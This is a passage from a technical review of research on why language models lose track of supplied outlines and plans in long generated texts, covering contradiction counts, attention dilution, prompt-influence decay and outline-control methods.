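Wan and Chen had the models write stories of up to 100,000 words chapter by chapter, with the full outline in the prompt each time. They counted contradictions, such as a character who knows something too early. With a structured record of characters, events and unresolved plot threads, GPT-5.6 Luna made 6.8 contradictions per 10,000 words in the shortest stories and 7.2 in the longest. With a running summary instead of the record, the rate rose from 6.7 to 9.4. So a story can be ten times longer without being much less consistent, at least when the software supplies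 the outline and a good record for every chapter. These rates don't measure plan adherence, however, because a story can include every event in its outline and still contradict itself on details such as the colour of someone's eyes.

Wan and Chen also found that a grader reading a whole story of 50,000 or 100,000 words at once overlooked many contradictions, which made long stories look better than they were. In an earlier version of their system, the measured error rate fell by about 40% between 20,000 and 50,000 words, and by a similar proportion again between 50,000 and 100,000. They therefore counted only errors that surfaced in roughly the last 10,000 words, with all the earlier text available as evidence. In a test of plan adherence, the same weakness would instead make the longest texts seem to follow their plans worse than they do, because a plan point that the grader overlooked would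 look like an omission.

*Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used 2,000 prompts, each asking for a story of 8,000 to 10,000 words in a single request. GPT-5 averaged 9,050 words and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 8,929, while the older GPT-4o averaged 1,241. Li, Guo and colleagues counted only 0.11 contradictions per 10,000 words for GPT-5. Wan and Chen, using a newer grader and a revised procedure, counted about 8 for the later GPT-5.6 Luna writing in one pass. The newer model is unlikely to be seventy times worse, so these rates are useful mainly for comparisons within a study.

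*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) comes closest to measuring adherence by position in a recent frontier model. It reports 1,650 sessions with Claude Code, a program in which Claude models edit software. Most sessions used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and some used Opus 4.6 or 4.7. The model had to begin every new or modified function with a particular comment, a rule given in a file of project instructions. This is a standing rule rather than a plan for a sequence of events, but it is easy to understand and a program can check whether the model followed it. The comment never appeared when the rule was left out of the file.

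Each additional function in a session came with about 5.6% lower odds of obeying the rule. At a constant rate, a model that obeyed it 90% of the time in the first function would do so about 80% of the time in the fifteenth. The actual decline was uneven, with much of it in the first three or four functions. The pattern was clear in only two of the three tasks that involved many functions, and McMillan noticed it during the analysis rather than predicting it. Later functions may also differ in kind from earlier ones. If the model writes the main function first and small helpers afterwards, it might leave the comment out of the helpers for reasons unrelated to how much it has already written.

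None of these studies tests how closely a leading model of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, follows a long supplied outline from beginning to end. The steep falls in VOLTBench and LongGenBench shouldn't be taken as estimates for such models, particularly where the tested models stopped after a few hundred words. But the problem may not have gone away, since McMillan found that adherence declined in 2026 Claude models under a rule they clearly understood.

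### Steady decline or sudden failure

The shape of the decline differs between studies. Zierstek and colleagues found an uneven decline over a whole book. In VOLTBench, most models did well up to 50 sections and then reached a limit. McMillan found the steepest decline near the start. Li, Guo and colleagues found that the number of contradictions grew roughly in proportion to length. For six of the seven error types whose positions they report, the average contradiction came between 34% and 49% of the way through the story, so the contradictions weren't concentrated at the end.

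Average adherence can also fall gradually when individual books depart from their plans suddenly. In a set of ten books of ten chapters each, the first might follow its plan only in chapter 1, the second through chapter 2, and so on up to the tenth, which follows it throughout. Average adherence would then fall steadily from 100% in chapter 1 to 10% in chapter 10. Most of the failures that He and colleagues describe are abrupt. The gradual decline in the Pageshift results could mean that adherence slips a little in every book, or that a growing minority of books stop following their plans altogether. Distinguishing the two would require scores for individual books.

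If adherence fell gradually, a writer could expect every late chapter to need some correction. If it fell suddenly, it would make more sense to find where the text went wrong and regenerate it from there.

### Length or the number of demands

Longer tasks usually have more constraints to remember as well as more text to write. In VOLTBench, the number of constraints rises with the number of sections, so either the constraints or the length could cause a fall in adherence. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested the number of constraints on its own by having five models write short essays under 10 to 160 simultaneous rules, most about words to include or avoid. By 80 rules, no model produced an essay that obeyed all of them.

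This shows that a model can fail to follow many instructions at once even when its output is short, but the measure is strict because an essay must satisfy all 80 rules to pass. A model that followed each rule independently 95% of the time would pass on fewer than 2% of essays. A score of zero is therefore compatible with fairly good adherence to individual rules, and it doesn't show how often the model would miss a given plan point.

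Wu and colleagues come closer to isolating length, because both versions of their tasks have the same seven instructions, and a template assigns their positions at random. Late instructions are therefore no harder on average than early ones of the same kind, so a drop in adherence at later positions is good evidence that something about the preceding text matters. Comparing the short and long versions isolates length less well, because a weekly diary becomes a daily one with seven times as many entries, and recurring instructions come due more often.

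In McMillan's experiment, lengthening the instruction file from 25 to 500 lines made no detectable difference to how often the models obeyed the rule, and a statistical test favoured no effect. This is some evidence that adding text does not always reduce compliance. Compliance differed by 26.2 percentage points between reorganising an existing page layout and building a new analytics page, although both tasks involved a similar number of functions. For comparison, the Pageshift model lost 14.6 points between the second chapter and the last.

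To separate these influences, an experimenter would have to keep the plan and the number of sections fixed and vary only the requested length of each section. The same plan points would then come after 2,000 words in one version and after 20,000 in another. They would also have to discard texts that end early or count them separately, because these would make length look more harmful to adherence than it is.

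## Why the plan loses its hold

There are three main explanations for why a plan loses influence. The model may use up the plan too early, the plan's share of attention may shrink as the text grows, or the model may start to follow the text it has already generated instead of the plan. All three could be true at once, but each explains some faults better than others. Using up the plan early would produce front-loading, while a shrinking share of attention would mainly harm later points.

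### Using up the plan early

Developers usually train language models by *teacher forcing*. The model predicts each token in a training text from the real tokens before it, even if it would have predicted those tokens wrongly. When it later generates text, it has to continue from its own output, including any mistakes, which it hasn't been trained to recover from. This mismatch between training and generation is called *exposure bias*.

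Li and colleagues suggest that exposure bias contributes to front-loading by making a model rely too heavily on the words it has just produced. They also suspect decoding, the step in which the software picks each token from the model's probabilities. The model gives its highest probabilities to content from the outline, so that content comes out first and the outline is soon used up. They don't test this combined hypothesis.

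To see how decoding could have this effect, suppose the articles in the training data spread three plan points over thirty sentences. At each sentence boundary, there is on average about a 10% chance that the next sentence takes up a plan point. If a model learned this rate and the software sampled sentences according to their probabilities, the output would spread the points out much as the articles did. But thousands of possible sentences share the other 90%, so each of them is far less likely than the plan point. Software that always took the most likely sentence would therefore use up all three plan points at the first three boundaries. Real decoding works on tokens and usually includes some randomness, which should weaken the effect. If this explanation is right, front-loading should get worse as the randomness is turned down, which would be easy to test.

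There is more evidence on exposure bias, though none of it involves outlines. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) describes a small model trained to imitate a larger one. The experimenters kept a running total, token by token, of how far the two models' predictions diverged, first on reference text and then on text the small model had written. The gap between the two totals widened as the text got longer. It would widen even if the extra error per token stayed the same, so this result doesn't show that the error per token grows with length.

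*Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) describes a similar experiment, in which a model with 4 billion parameters learned from reasoning written by larger models. The larger models also had trouble predicting how the small model's reasoning would continue, and their predictions moved further from their usual ones as the text grew. So a model may do worse when it continues unfamiliar text, even if it didn't write that text.

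Researchers disagree about how much these errors compound. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues that a model fails to notice a small error, builds on it and ends in logical collapse. Yann LeCun put forward the simplest version of this argument in 2023. If each token has a probability e of being wrong, a text of n tokens is entirely correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. When e is 0.1%, this probability is 37% for 1,000 tokens and less than 0.01% for 10,000.

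*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that the formula treats errors as independent, even though a model can look back at what it has written and error rates sometimes fall partway through a text. *Do SpeechLMs Hear Their Own Opinions?* (2026) also notes in its literature review that Schmidt questioned in 2019 how large exposure bias is in open-ended generation, which includes stories.

Exposure bias seems to explain drift better than it explains front-loading. It predicts errors that accumulate as the text gets longer, but a front-loaded text goes wrong in its first few sentences, before the model has written much that could mislead it.

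### Keeping track of what is done

Models may also lose track of the plan because they have no explicit record of which points they have finished. In the cookie article, BART goes through the plan a second time, as one would expect if it had failed to infer what it had already covered.

Models do carry some information about response length in their *hidden states*, the lists of numbers they compute at each token. Researchers read this information with *probes*, small models trained to predict a property of the text from the hidden states. In *LARFT* (2026), probes could recover the length of a finished response from the hidden state at its last token, from as early as the second layer of the network. Probes on deeper layers could also partly predict the final length from the first token of the response.

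Researchers have also probed models for content they have yet to write. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) used probes to predict choices such as which animal would become a story's character. The probes were accurate at the start of a response, less so in the middle and more so again towards the end. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) found that the models' predictions depended most on recent computations, although the models also kept information about valid continuations they hadn't used.

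A model that tracks its own length has part of what it needs to pace itself through a plan. But none of these experiments tested whether models also track which items on a supplied list remain, and the weaker results in the middle of a response give some reason to doubt that they do.

Training on short outputs may be another cause, though it can't be the whole explanation. If the training examples rarely run beyond a few thousand tokens, a model gets little practice at using a plan after 10,000 tokens. But Zierstek and colleagues trained a model on whole books, and it still followed its plan less closely over the course of a book. Their training sequences averaged about 107,000 tokens, including the plans, with a cap of 262,144. The plans were summaries of the books, so the training examples showed chapters that matched their plans from beginning to end.

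### The arithmetic of dilution

Attention weights sum to one, so as the context gets longer, the share available to any single useful token falls. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) lists this as one of three separate difficulties that grow with length. *Dilution* is the fall in the plan's share of attention as generated text accumulates.

It is easy to calculate if attention is uniform. Let the plan have P tokens and the generated text t tokens, and ignore the rest of the request. Each token gets a weight of 1/(P + t), so the plan as a whole gets

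P / (P + t)

For the average fiction outline in WPOG (165 tokens) and the average news outline in CDM (56 tokens), the share would fall as follows:

| Tokens generated | Share of a 165-token plan | Share of a 56-token plan |
|---|---|---|
| 165 | 50% | 25% |
| 542 (average WPOG story) | 23% | 9% |
| 781 (average CDM article) | 17% | 7% |
| 10,000 | 1.6% | 0.6% |

Real attention is far from uniform, and a model can favour its plan. Suppose the attention logit of every plan token is higher than that of every other token by an amount g. The softmax function multiplies the plan's weights by eᵍ relative to the others, and its share becomes

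P × eᵍ / (P × eᵍ + t)

With g at 3, the 165-token plan keeps 86% of the attention after 542 tokens, 25% after 10,000, and only about 3% after 100,000. A fixed advantage therefore delays dilution but doesn't stop it. To keep the plan's share at one half, g has to equal ln(t/P), which is 0 after 165 tokens, 4.1 after 10,000 and 6.4 after 100,000. This arithmetic doesn't rule out a model learning to raise g as the text grows, so experiments are needed to show whether plans really fade.

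Models also often place much of their attention on tokens that contribute almost nothing, such as the first token or punctuation. These tokens are called *attention sinks* because they absorb weight that isn't needed elsewhere. In one example of about 4,000 tokens from *FocuSFT* (2026), a model put only 13.5% of its attention on the content of its context after standard fine-tuning. The plan and the generated text have to share the attention that doesn't go to sinks.

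Tests of reading long inputs provide good evidence that dilution does harm. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) reports a test in which a model had to find a fact hidden in a long input. Its accuracy was 99% at 16,000 tokens, 75% at 32,000 and 1% at 64,000. When the experimenters multiplied the model's attention logits by a factor that grew with the logarithm of the input length, accuracy stayed at or above 98% up to 128,000 tokens.

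The same correction did less for harder tasks. When the input contained several similar facts, accuracy at 128,000 tokens rose from 0% to 48%. In a task that required following a chain of variables, it rose only from 0% to 6%, and it had been poor even at 16,000 tokens. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) gives the same flattening of attention as the reason models fail to find the right document in inputs of around a million tokens. A plan at the start of a long output is in a similar position to the hidden fact, except that it competes for attention with tokens the model itself has written.

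Dilution doesn't explain front-loading well. BART processes the outline in a separate part of the network, the encoder. The part that writes the text has attention layers reserved for the encoder's output, with weights that sum to one over the outline alone, so the generated text can't draw any of that attention away. GPT-2 keeps the outline and the text in a single context. If dilution were the main cause of front-loading, BART should front-load much less than GPT-2. In the news experiments of Li and colleagues, BART-base had a Peak-value Distance of 1.09 and the similarly sized GPT-2-base had 1.21, so BART's plan points were bunched at least as tightly.

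### How fast a prompt fades

*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) comes closest to measuring how a prompt loses influence. Xiang gave a model two different prompts, followed each with the same human-written passage, and compared the model's hidden states at the same points in the passage. Because the passage was identical, any difference had to come from the prompts. If the model had written its own continuations, the two texts would soon have diverged, and a difference in hidden states might only have reflected the different text.

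One pair of prompts differed in whether it was raining or snowing in Paris. Other pairs were paraphrases, translations into French, or unrelated sentences. For the main results, Xiang used 100 pairs of each kind and eight Wikipedia passages per pair, and counted only the part of the difference that all eight passages shared.

The difference shrank approximately as a power of t, the number of tokens since the prompt:

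difference ∝ t^(−α)

Beyond the first couple of layers, the exponent α was about 0.55 to 0.7 in trained models. At an α of 0.6, the difference shrinks by about a third each time the text doubles in length, and to a quarter when the text becomes ten times as long. In networks with random weights, α was mostly between 0.2 and 0.5, so training made the prompt's influence fade faster.

The rate hardly depended on how different the prompts were. In the last layer measured in Pythia-160m, a small open model, α was 0.70 for two unrelated sentences and 0.69 for sentences that differed in one word. The unrelated sentences produced a larger initial difference, but it shrank in the same proportion. If plans behave the same way, emphatic wording would give a plan more influence throughout the text without slowing the decline.

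Xiang also ran a preliminary version with passages that the model had generated from the prompt, and α changed by no more than 0.1. Prompts fade about as fast when a human wrote the text that follows, so exposure bias can't be the main reason for this kind of fading.

Applying these results to plans requires caution. The models had between 160 million and 1.5 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and none of those in the main measurements had been trained to follow instructions. The prompts in the main experiments averaged about 26 to 32 tokens, and the measurements stopped at about 2,000 tokens of text. More importantly, the passages had nothing to do with the prompts. A prompt about the weather in Paris doesn't help a model predict an unrelated Wikipedia article, but an outline does help it predict the rest of a text that follows the outline, so the influence of a real plan may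 well fade more slowly.

### An upper bound

Xiang also proves that the difference must eventually fade. Let δ(t) be its size in the final layer after t tokens, P the length of the longer prompt and L the number of layers. Then

δ(t) ≤ C × P × (L + ln t)^(L − 1) / t

where C depends on the network but not on t or P. In words, once the text becomes long enough, the prompt's influence falls roughly in proportion to 1/t or faster. The logarithmic factors can slow this down, but they grow much more slowly than t itself. The proof assumes that attention logits have a maximum size and that the inputs to the network's normalisation steps don't get too close to zero.

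We trace the difference up through the layers. At any position in the passage, it can come from the same position in the layer below or through attention, which can carry it along two paths. On the *direct* path, the model attends to the prompt itself, and dilution limits this contribution to a constant times P/t. On the *relay* path, the model attends to earlier tokens of the passage whose hidden states have already been influenced by the prompt.

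The first layer has no relay, because the passage tokens start out identical in both runs. The difference there is at most a constant times P/t. In the second layer, the relay roughly averages the first-layer differences over all earlier positions. The average of P/1, P/2 and so on up to P/t is about P × ln t / t, so the relay adds a factor of ln t. Each further layer can add another, which gives the power L − 1.

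For trained models, the bound is far too loose to be useful at any length Xiang measured. It is informative only when t is much larger than P × e^Δ, where Δ is the gap between the highest and lowest attention logits at a position. In the early layers of trained Pythia-160m, the median gap was 17 to 18. With a plan of P = 165 tokens, P × e^17 is about four billion tokens. The measured exponents of 0.55 to 0.7 are therefore consistent with the theorem but don't follow from it.

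The bound also applies to next-token probabilities, but only if the preceding text is the same. Over a long text, the small effects it allows at each token can add up without limit, so the bound doesn't rule out a lasting influence of the prompt on the text as a whole.

The measurements of the two paths are easier to interpret in untrained networks. In these networks, the relay carried 73% to 97% of the difference that remained late in the passage, beyond the first layer. In trained Pythia-160m it carried about half, but the direct and relayed parts partly cancelled each other, and Xiang treats only their sum as reliable. The relay began to weaken after roughly 0.3 to 1 billion tokens of training, before attention sinks had formed, so sinks can't have started the fading.

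### Cancelling dilution

If dilution causes the fading, then removing it should make the fading stop. Xiang tested this by adding log(n/P) to the attention logits of the prompt tokens, where n is the number of tokens in the context so far. This is almost the same growing advantage as in the calculation above. Each layer has several attention mechanisms running side by side, called *heads*, and in a second version Xiang fitted the strength of the boost separately for each head. The results for α in trained Pythia-160m were:

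| Layer | No boost | Same boost for all heads | Boost fitted to each head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.29 | −0.12 |
| 6 | 0.56 | 0.11 | −0.09 |
| 11 | 0.65 | 0.25 | −0.01 |

An α of 0 means the prompt's influence doesn't fade, and a negative α means it grows. In the untrained network, both versions reduced α to 0.10 or less in every layer measured.

The boost might have worked just by disrupting the network, so Xiang also applied it to a stretch of the same length at the start of the passage. This lowered α in layer 11 from 0.65 to 0.53, compared with 0.25 when the boost was on the prompt. Even this small reduction makes sense, because the first tokens of the passage carry traces of the prompt. The disruption was still considerable: the boost on the prompt raised perplexity by 16%, and the version fitted to each head raised it by 140% or more. (Milder boosts helped small chat models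 keep to an instruction, with side effects of their own.)

Xiang concludes that dilution is necessary for the fading in these networks. The evidence is strong for the untrained networks, where attention is close to uniform and the prompt still fades. It is weaker for the trained networks, because a boost that grows with length would also offset other causes of falling attention to the prompt, such as a learned preference for recent text. The experiment shows that prompts fade because the model attends to them less, but not how much of that decline comes from dilution and how much from what the model has learned.

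### When the text takes over

The generated text takes up attention and also indicates to the model what kind of text it is writing. Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026) show this in *Production and Perception in LLMs* with short poems about animals. They had Llama-3.1-8B write 100 tokens of a poem in response to a request such as "Please write a poem about a hedgehog", and recorded the probability the model gave each token. They then fed the same poem back to the model after different prompts and recorded the probabilities again. One prompt reworded the request, and another presented the poem and asked for a rating.

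Over 1,089 topics, the probabilities differed by an average of 0.034 between the original request and the request for a rating, and by 0.010 between the two ways of asking for a poem. The gap was largest at the start and fell from about 0.041 at the tenth token to 0.020 at the hundredth, according to the curve that Marklová and colleagues fitted. Their explanation is that the poem itself increasingly determines what comes next, whichever prompt came before it. Some of the decline could also come from poems becoming more predictable as they go on, since two probabilities close to 1 can't differ by much.

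It is less clear whether the prompt's influence would disappear in a longer text. The fitted curves for nine of twelve prompt combinations levelled off at 0.018 or higher, roughly half the average gap. In two of the four other models tested, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-7B, the gap didn't shrink to the level produced by rewording alone. All five models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and 100 tokens is too short to distinguish a slow decline from a permanent effect. The prompts also named the same animal, so the experiment shows how the framing of a task fades but not how its content does.

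The takeover matters because points the text hasn't covered yet still have to come from the plan. Suppose a model has written the first half of the cookie article. The queue, the hired queuers and the resale are now in the text, so later sentences can stay consistent with them even if the plan has little influence. The food frenzies in other countries aren't in the text yet, so the model has to get them from the plan when the plan's influence is weakest.

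Xiang found a similar division when models wrote freely from different prompts. By 512 tokens, a classifier could no longer tell from a short stretch of the output which detail, paraphrase or genre the prompt had contained. It could still identify the prompt's language 81% of the time for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 84% for Pythia-160m, where guessing would give 50%. When the same fixed passage followed each prompt instead, differences in language faded from the hidden states about as fast as differences in a single word. Language probably persists in free writing because a French prompt leads to a French first sentence, which leads to another. These results come from only three scenes. If the same holds for plans, a novel should keep its requested tense, tone and setting because each page reinforces them, but the earlier pages would not reinforce an event planned for chapter 20 in the same way.

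Larger models show a pattern that fits this account. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) tested how well models such as DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B followed a formatting instruction while working on another task, such as a maths problem. Compliance fell most for instructions that applied at the end of the response. DeepSeek's compliance with a required ending fell by 50%. Compliance fell much less for rules that applied throughout, such as never using a comma.

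The explanation given there is that a constant rule can influence every token, whereas a deferred instruction is no longer salient by the time it is needed. A comma-free text also gives the model an example to continue, but nothing in a half-finished answer points to the required ending. A simpler possibility is that the model tends to stop after answering a maths problem, even when it could still use the instruction.

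*Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) offers a simplified theory of this competition, in which both the instructions and the rest of the context are sources of rules. At each step, some instruction rules apply alongside some competing rules, including those derived from the text generated so far. The model breaks an instruction when the competing rules dominate. Under this theory, the plan supplies a fixed set of rules, while every new paragraph can add competing ones.

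Front-loading would make the takeover worse. If the opening covers every plan point, the plan offers nothing new for the rest of the text, and the model can only elaborate on those points or repeat them. BART's cookie article did both. In a text that isn't front-loaded, the model should follow late points less well than early ones. Wu and colleagues found this kind of decline in LongGenBench, although texts that stopped early may account for part of it.

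### Attention weights as evidence

Several recent experiments suggest that attention weights are a poor guide to how much a model is using its plan, so developers may not be able to rely on them to spot trouble during generation.

Zierstek and colleagues examined attention in 128 generated books. While their model wrote a chapter, roughly half of its attention stayed within that chapter and the other half went to earlier context, including the prompt, the book plan, the character descriptions and the chapter plans. When one first chapter turned to alliances and rivalries between factions, attention to the section describing the rules of the story's world rose sharply. Zierstek and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the model keeps using its plans throughout a book. But the model followed later chapter plans less closely than early ones.

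The figure of one half is also weak evidence that the model keeps attending to the plan. In later chapters, the earlier material includes all the previous chapters as well as the plans. In a typical training book, plans made up about 43% of the tokens and prose about 57%. By the end of a twenty-chapter book with those proportions, the current chapter is only about 3% of the context, so uniform attention would put about 97% on earlier material. A model that keeps half its attention within the chapter therefore weights recent text heavily. Zierstek and colleagues report that attention to the plans remained strong in later chapters, but they don't give a separate percentage for it, so the plan's share could have fallen while the total for all earlier material stayed near one half.

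Xiang found a more general reason for doubt: attention to the prompt predicted how fast the prompt's influence faded only during a brief stage of training. Before that stage, most of the prompt's influence was relayed through other tokens, which the weights on the prompt didn't measure. Afterwards, attention sinks in the prompt received a lot of weight but carried nothing specific to its content. A token's contribution to the next layer depends on the information it holds as well as its weight, so a full stop with a large weight may contribute almost nothing.

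The same attention can also lead to different behaviour. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) found that most models attended to earlier occurrences of a word more than chance would predict, both among base models, which have only learned to continue text, and among models further trained to follow instructions. But the two groups behaved differently, and the relation between attention and behaviour also differed. Similarly, a model that attends strongly to a plan point might repeat it, develop it, or avoid it because the text has already covered it.

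Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, put more trust in attention. They use "cognitive fatigue" as an explicit analogy for the way outputs get worse during generation, and measure it with a Fatigue Index that combines three signals at every token:

- a fall in attention to the start of the prompt, with a weight of 0.40
- next-token probabilities that are too concentrated or too spread out, with a weight of 0.35
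- the distance between the current hidden state and the state at the end of the prompt, with a weight of 0.25

They tested the index mainly on 27,405 answers from OPT-2.7B, an older open model. On one of three question-answering datasets, it distinguished the most repetitive answers from the rest with an AUROC of about 0.98. AUROC is the probability that a random repetitive answer scores higher than a random other answer, so guessing would give 0.5. The spread of the probabilities alone gave 0.95, and the distance between hidden states alone gave 0.93. Attention alone gave 0.31, which is worse than guessing and suggests that the model attended to the prompt more when it wrote the repetitive answers.

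Marwah and colleagues still give attention the highest weight because they say it reflects instruction following, not repetition. They don't test this, and they acknowledge that the index isn't validated for departures from instructions that don't show up as repetition. The answers were at most 120 tokens long, and the index rose most sharply within the first five tokens, which doesn't look much like a plan slowly losing influence over thousands of words. Their attention measure includes the first tokens of the prompt, where attention sinks often form, so it has the weakness that Xiang describes.

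*HIPO* (2026), a paper on training models to prioritise some instructions over others, takes a middle position. It treats attention weights as a signature that can help explain a change in behaviour, but not as proof of its cause. That seems reasonable when the behaviour has been measured separately. If a model's attention to its plan and its adherence both fall, the weights suggest where to look for the cause. If attention stays high while adherence falls, as may have happened in the Pageshift model, the adherence scores are better evidence of whether the model is following the plan.

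Blocking a model's access to its plan is a better test of whether it uses the plan than measuring its attention. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) treats its attention profiles as merely descriptive and relies on *masking*, which prevents the model from attending to chosen tokens. In one case, a model given an instruction of about 1,850 tokens attended mostly to the opening statement of the task and the closing rule about format, and little to the detailed criteria in between. The model may have ignored the criteria, or it may have needed only a little attention to apply them. Masking the criteria alone would help to distinguish the two.

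The same method would work for a long text. An experimenter could let a model write the first twenty sentences of an article with access to its outline, then mask the outline and compare the result with an unmasked version. If the outline's remaining points appear equally often in both versions, the model had stopped using it by sentence twenty, however much it still attended to the outline.

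## Writing from one plan point at a time

A model that sees only one plan point at a time can't cover the later points in its opening paragraphs. Li and colleagues based their *outline control* (OC) method on this idea. The model writes a passage for the first point, then continues with a passage for each remaining point in order. They tried OC with models they had fine-tuned and models they only prompted, but only the fine-tuned version hides the later points.

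### Cutting up the training texts

The two datasets pair whole texts with whole outlines, but a model that writes one passage per point has to learn from passages paired with single points. OC therefore cuts each training text into as many consecutive snippets as its outline has points and matches them in order. Training reduces the model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts the training text. For each point, OC counts only the matching snippet in the loss and masks the other pairs.

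The trained model then writes in the same way. If sᵢ is the passage for plan point oᵢ, and the plan has m points, the probability of the whole text is

P(y | o, x) = ∏ P(sᵢ | oᵢ, x, s₁ … sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1 to m

Ordinary generation conditions every factor on the whole outline. Here, each factor is conditioned on a single point, the opening x, and the passages written so far.

If an article is cut into snippets in the wrong places, the model can learn to ignore the plan point paired with each snippet. Suppose a news article gives its three main facts in the first four sentences, and a program cuts it into equal thirds. The second and third snippets would then contain little about their points.

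Li and colleagues compared two ways of cutting. The *average partition* gives every snippet the same number of sentences. It would work well for the CNN cookie article, whose plan points appear in sentences 3, 6 and 9. Cutting its twelve sentences after the fourth and the eighth puts each point in its own snippet. The alternative, *greedy search*, looks for the cut that makes this quantity smallest:

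L = α × Σᵢ Σⱼ dist(oᵢ, yⱼ) + β × Σᵢ (|sᵢ| − μ)², where j runs over the sentences in snippet i

The function dist measures how far sentence yⱼ is from plan point oᵢ in content, |sᵢ| is the number of sentences in snippet sᵢ, and μ is the average snippet length. The first term favours snippets that resemble their plan points, and the second favours snippets of similar length. Li and colleagues set α to 0.8 and β to 0.05 after trying several combinations.

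A nine-sentence story with three plan points has no length penalty if it is split evenly, 3/3/3. In a 2/2/5 split, the snippets differ from the average length by −1, −1 and 2 sentences. The squares of these differences add up to 6, so the penalty is 0.05 × 6 = 0.30. Distances have a weight of 0.8, so the 2/2/5 split is chosen over the even one only if it lowers the total distance by more than 0.30 / 0.8 = 0.375. It moves three sentences to a different plan point (sentence 3 to the second, sentences 5 and 6 to the third), so their distances must fall by more than 0.125 on average.

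This requirement gets stricter as stories get longer, because the penalty grows with the square of the length. For an 18-sentence story split in the same proportions (4/4/10), the penalty is 1.20, and the six reassigned sentences each have to fit better by 0.25. At 36 sentences, each reassigned sentence has to fit better by 0.5, which is a large margin if distances run from 0 to 1. Longer texts would therefore tend to be cut into equal parts, even where the content is uneven. Dividing the length term by the number of sentences would prevent this.

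A greedy search can also miss the best cut. For short plans, a program could avoid this by scoring every cut, since there are only 406 ways to divide thirty sentences into three snippets.

With BART-base and GPT-2-base on the news dataset, greedy search performed significantly better than the average partition. But with either partitioning method, the models used the plan more evenly than the baseline did. This suggests that the evenness comes mostly from supplying the points separately, while a good partition mainly improves the text.

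### Prompting for one part at a time

With ChatGPT and Vicuna, OC uses a series of requests. The first gives the final goal, including the length, opening sentence and complete outline, and asks for the part about the first point. Each later request asks the model to continue with the part about the next point. A final request repeats the opening, outline and length, and asks the model to connect and polish the parts. Li and colleagues added this last request because the models forgot the original settings over several rounds. A three-point plan therefore takes four requests instead of one.

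The later points are in the context from the start, so the model can prepare for them but can also use them too early. The polishing step may also weaken control over where points appear, because the model rewrites the whole text with the whole outline in its prompt, which is how front-loading arises. Having the finished parts to copy probably limits this problem. Joining the parts without rewriting them would keep every point where it was.

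### How much outline control helped

The table gives the scores before and after OC. Peak-value Distance (PD) measures how far apart the plan points are in the text. Distribution Variation (DV) measures whether the points have their own sentences. Consistency Degree (CD) measures how much of the plan reappears in an outline made from the text.

| Model and dataset | DV | PD | CD |
|---|---|---|---|
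| BART-base, news (CDM) | 2.21 → 2.94 | 1.09 → 4.06 | 14.74 → 21.62 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, news (CDM) | 2.63 → 2.75 | 3.44 → 4.46 | 18.96 → 23.88 |
| BART-base, fiction (WPOG) | 1.97 → 2.76 | 1.42 → 3.94 | 10.94 → 19.63 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, fiction (WPOG) | 2.37 → 2.86 | 2.01 → 4.64 | 16.93 → 20.11 |

On news, OC closed about 39% of the gap between BART's PD and the human articles' PD, and about 20% of the gap for ChatGPT. On fiction, it closed 47% of the gap for BART and 56% for ChatGPT. For a three-point plan, a PD of 4.06 means the first and last peaks are about six sentences apart, compared with thirteen for the human average of 8.67.

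Some of the rise in PD is built into the method, since OC forces the points apart and PD measures how far apart they are. CD is more independent evidence because it doesn't use positions. BART's output was also less repetitive. On news, the share of distinct four-word sequences rose from 79.5% to 87.9%, close to the 89.2% in the journalists' writing.

Li and colleagues state that OC improved every baseline, but in their own figures for news, DV fell from 2.51 to 2.46 for BART-large, a bigger version of BART-base, although CD rose from 16.28 to 23.81. BART-large's PD rose only from 2.78 to 3.02, and Vicuna's only from 2.90 to 3.17. All six models tested on news ended with a PD between 3.0 and 4.5, regardless of where they started, so the models that front-loaded the most gained the most.

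They also argue that OC helps less with fiction because the fiction outlines already make the order of events clear. The evidence for this is mixed. BART's PD rose slightly more on news (2.97, against 2.52 on fiction), but its CD rose more on fiction. ChatGPT's PD rose more on fiction, and its CD rose more on news.

The student raters saw only texts that combined OC with Dual, so no readers rated OC alone. The experiments also tested texts of only up to about a thousand tokens, so each passage was a few hundred tokens long. With a three-point plan for a 10,000-token text, each passage would run to more than 3,000 tokens, long enough for the model to state its one point at the start and then drift away from it. Longer texts therefore need more detailed plans as well as more requests.

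### Re3, DOC and LongWriter

Systems for longer stories had already worked through outlines in pieces. Yang and colleagues had Re3 write four passages of 256 tokens for each of its three outline points. GPT-3's context in these experiments was limited to 1,024 tokens, too few to hold the whole story, so Re3 assembled a new prompt for every passage. Each prompt contained relevant facts about the characters and setting, the points already covered, a summary of recent events, the current point and the last passage word for word.

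In side-by-side comparisons, readers judged 64.0% of Re3's stories relevant to their premise, against 44.0% for GPT-3 continuing from the premise and its own recent text. The plan doesn't explain the whole difference, because Re3 also generated several candidates for each passage and kept the one that ranked best for coherence and relevance. In separate comparisons with the full system, the version without a plan scored 50.7% on relevance against the full system's 63.7%, and the version without ranking scored 42.7% against 63.3%.

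Supplying the plan again for every passage can also bring a story back to the plan after it strays, as one of the printed stories shows. In the outline, a woman named Shannon travels to the 19th century and falls in love with a man named Jaxon. The story begins by making Jaxon the partner of her friend Hannah. A model continuing only from its own text might well have kept them together, but the later prompts still contained the plan, and the story returned to Shannon and Jaxon.

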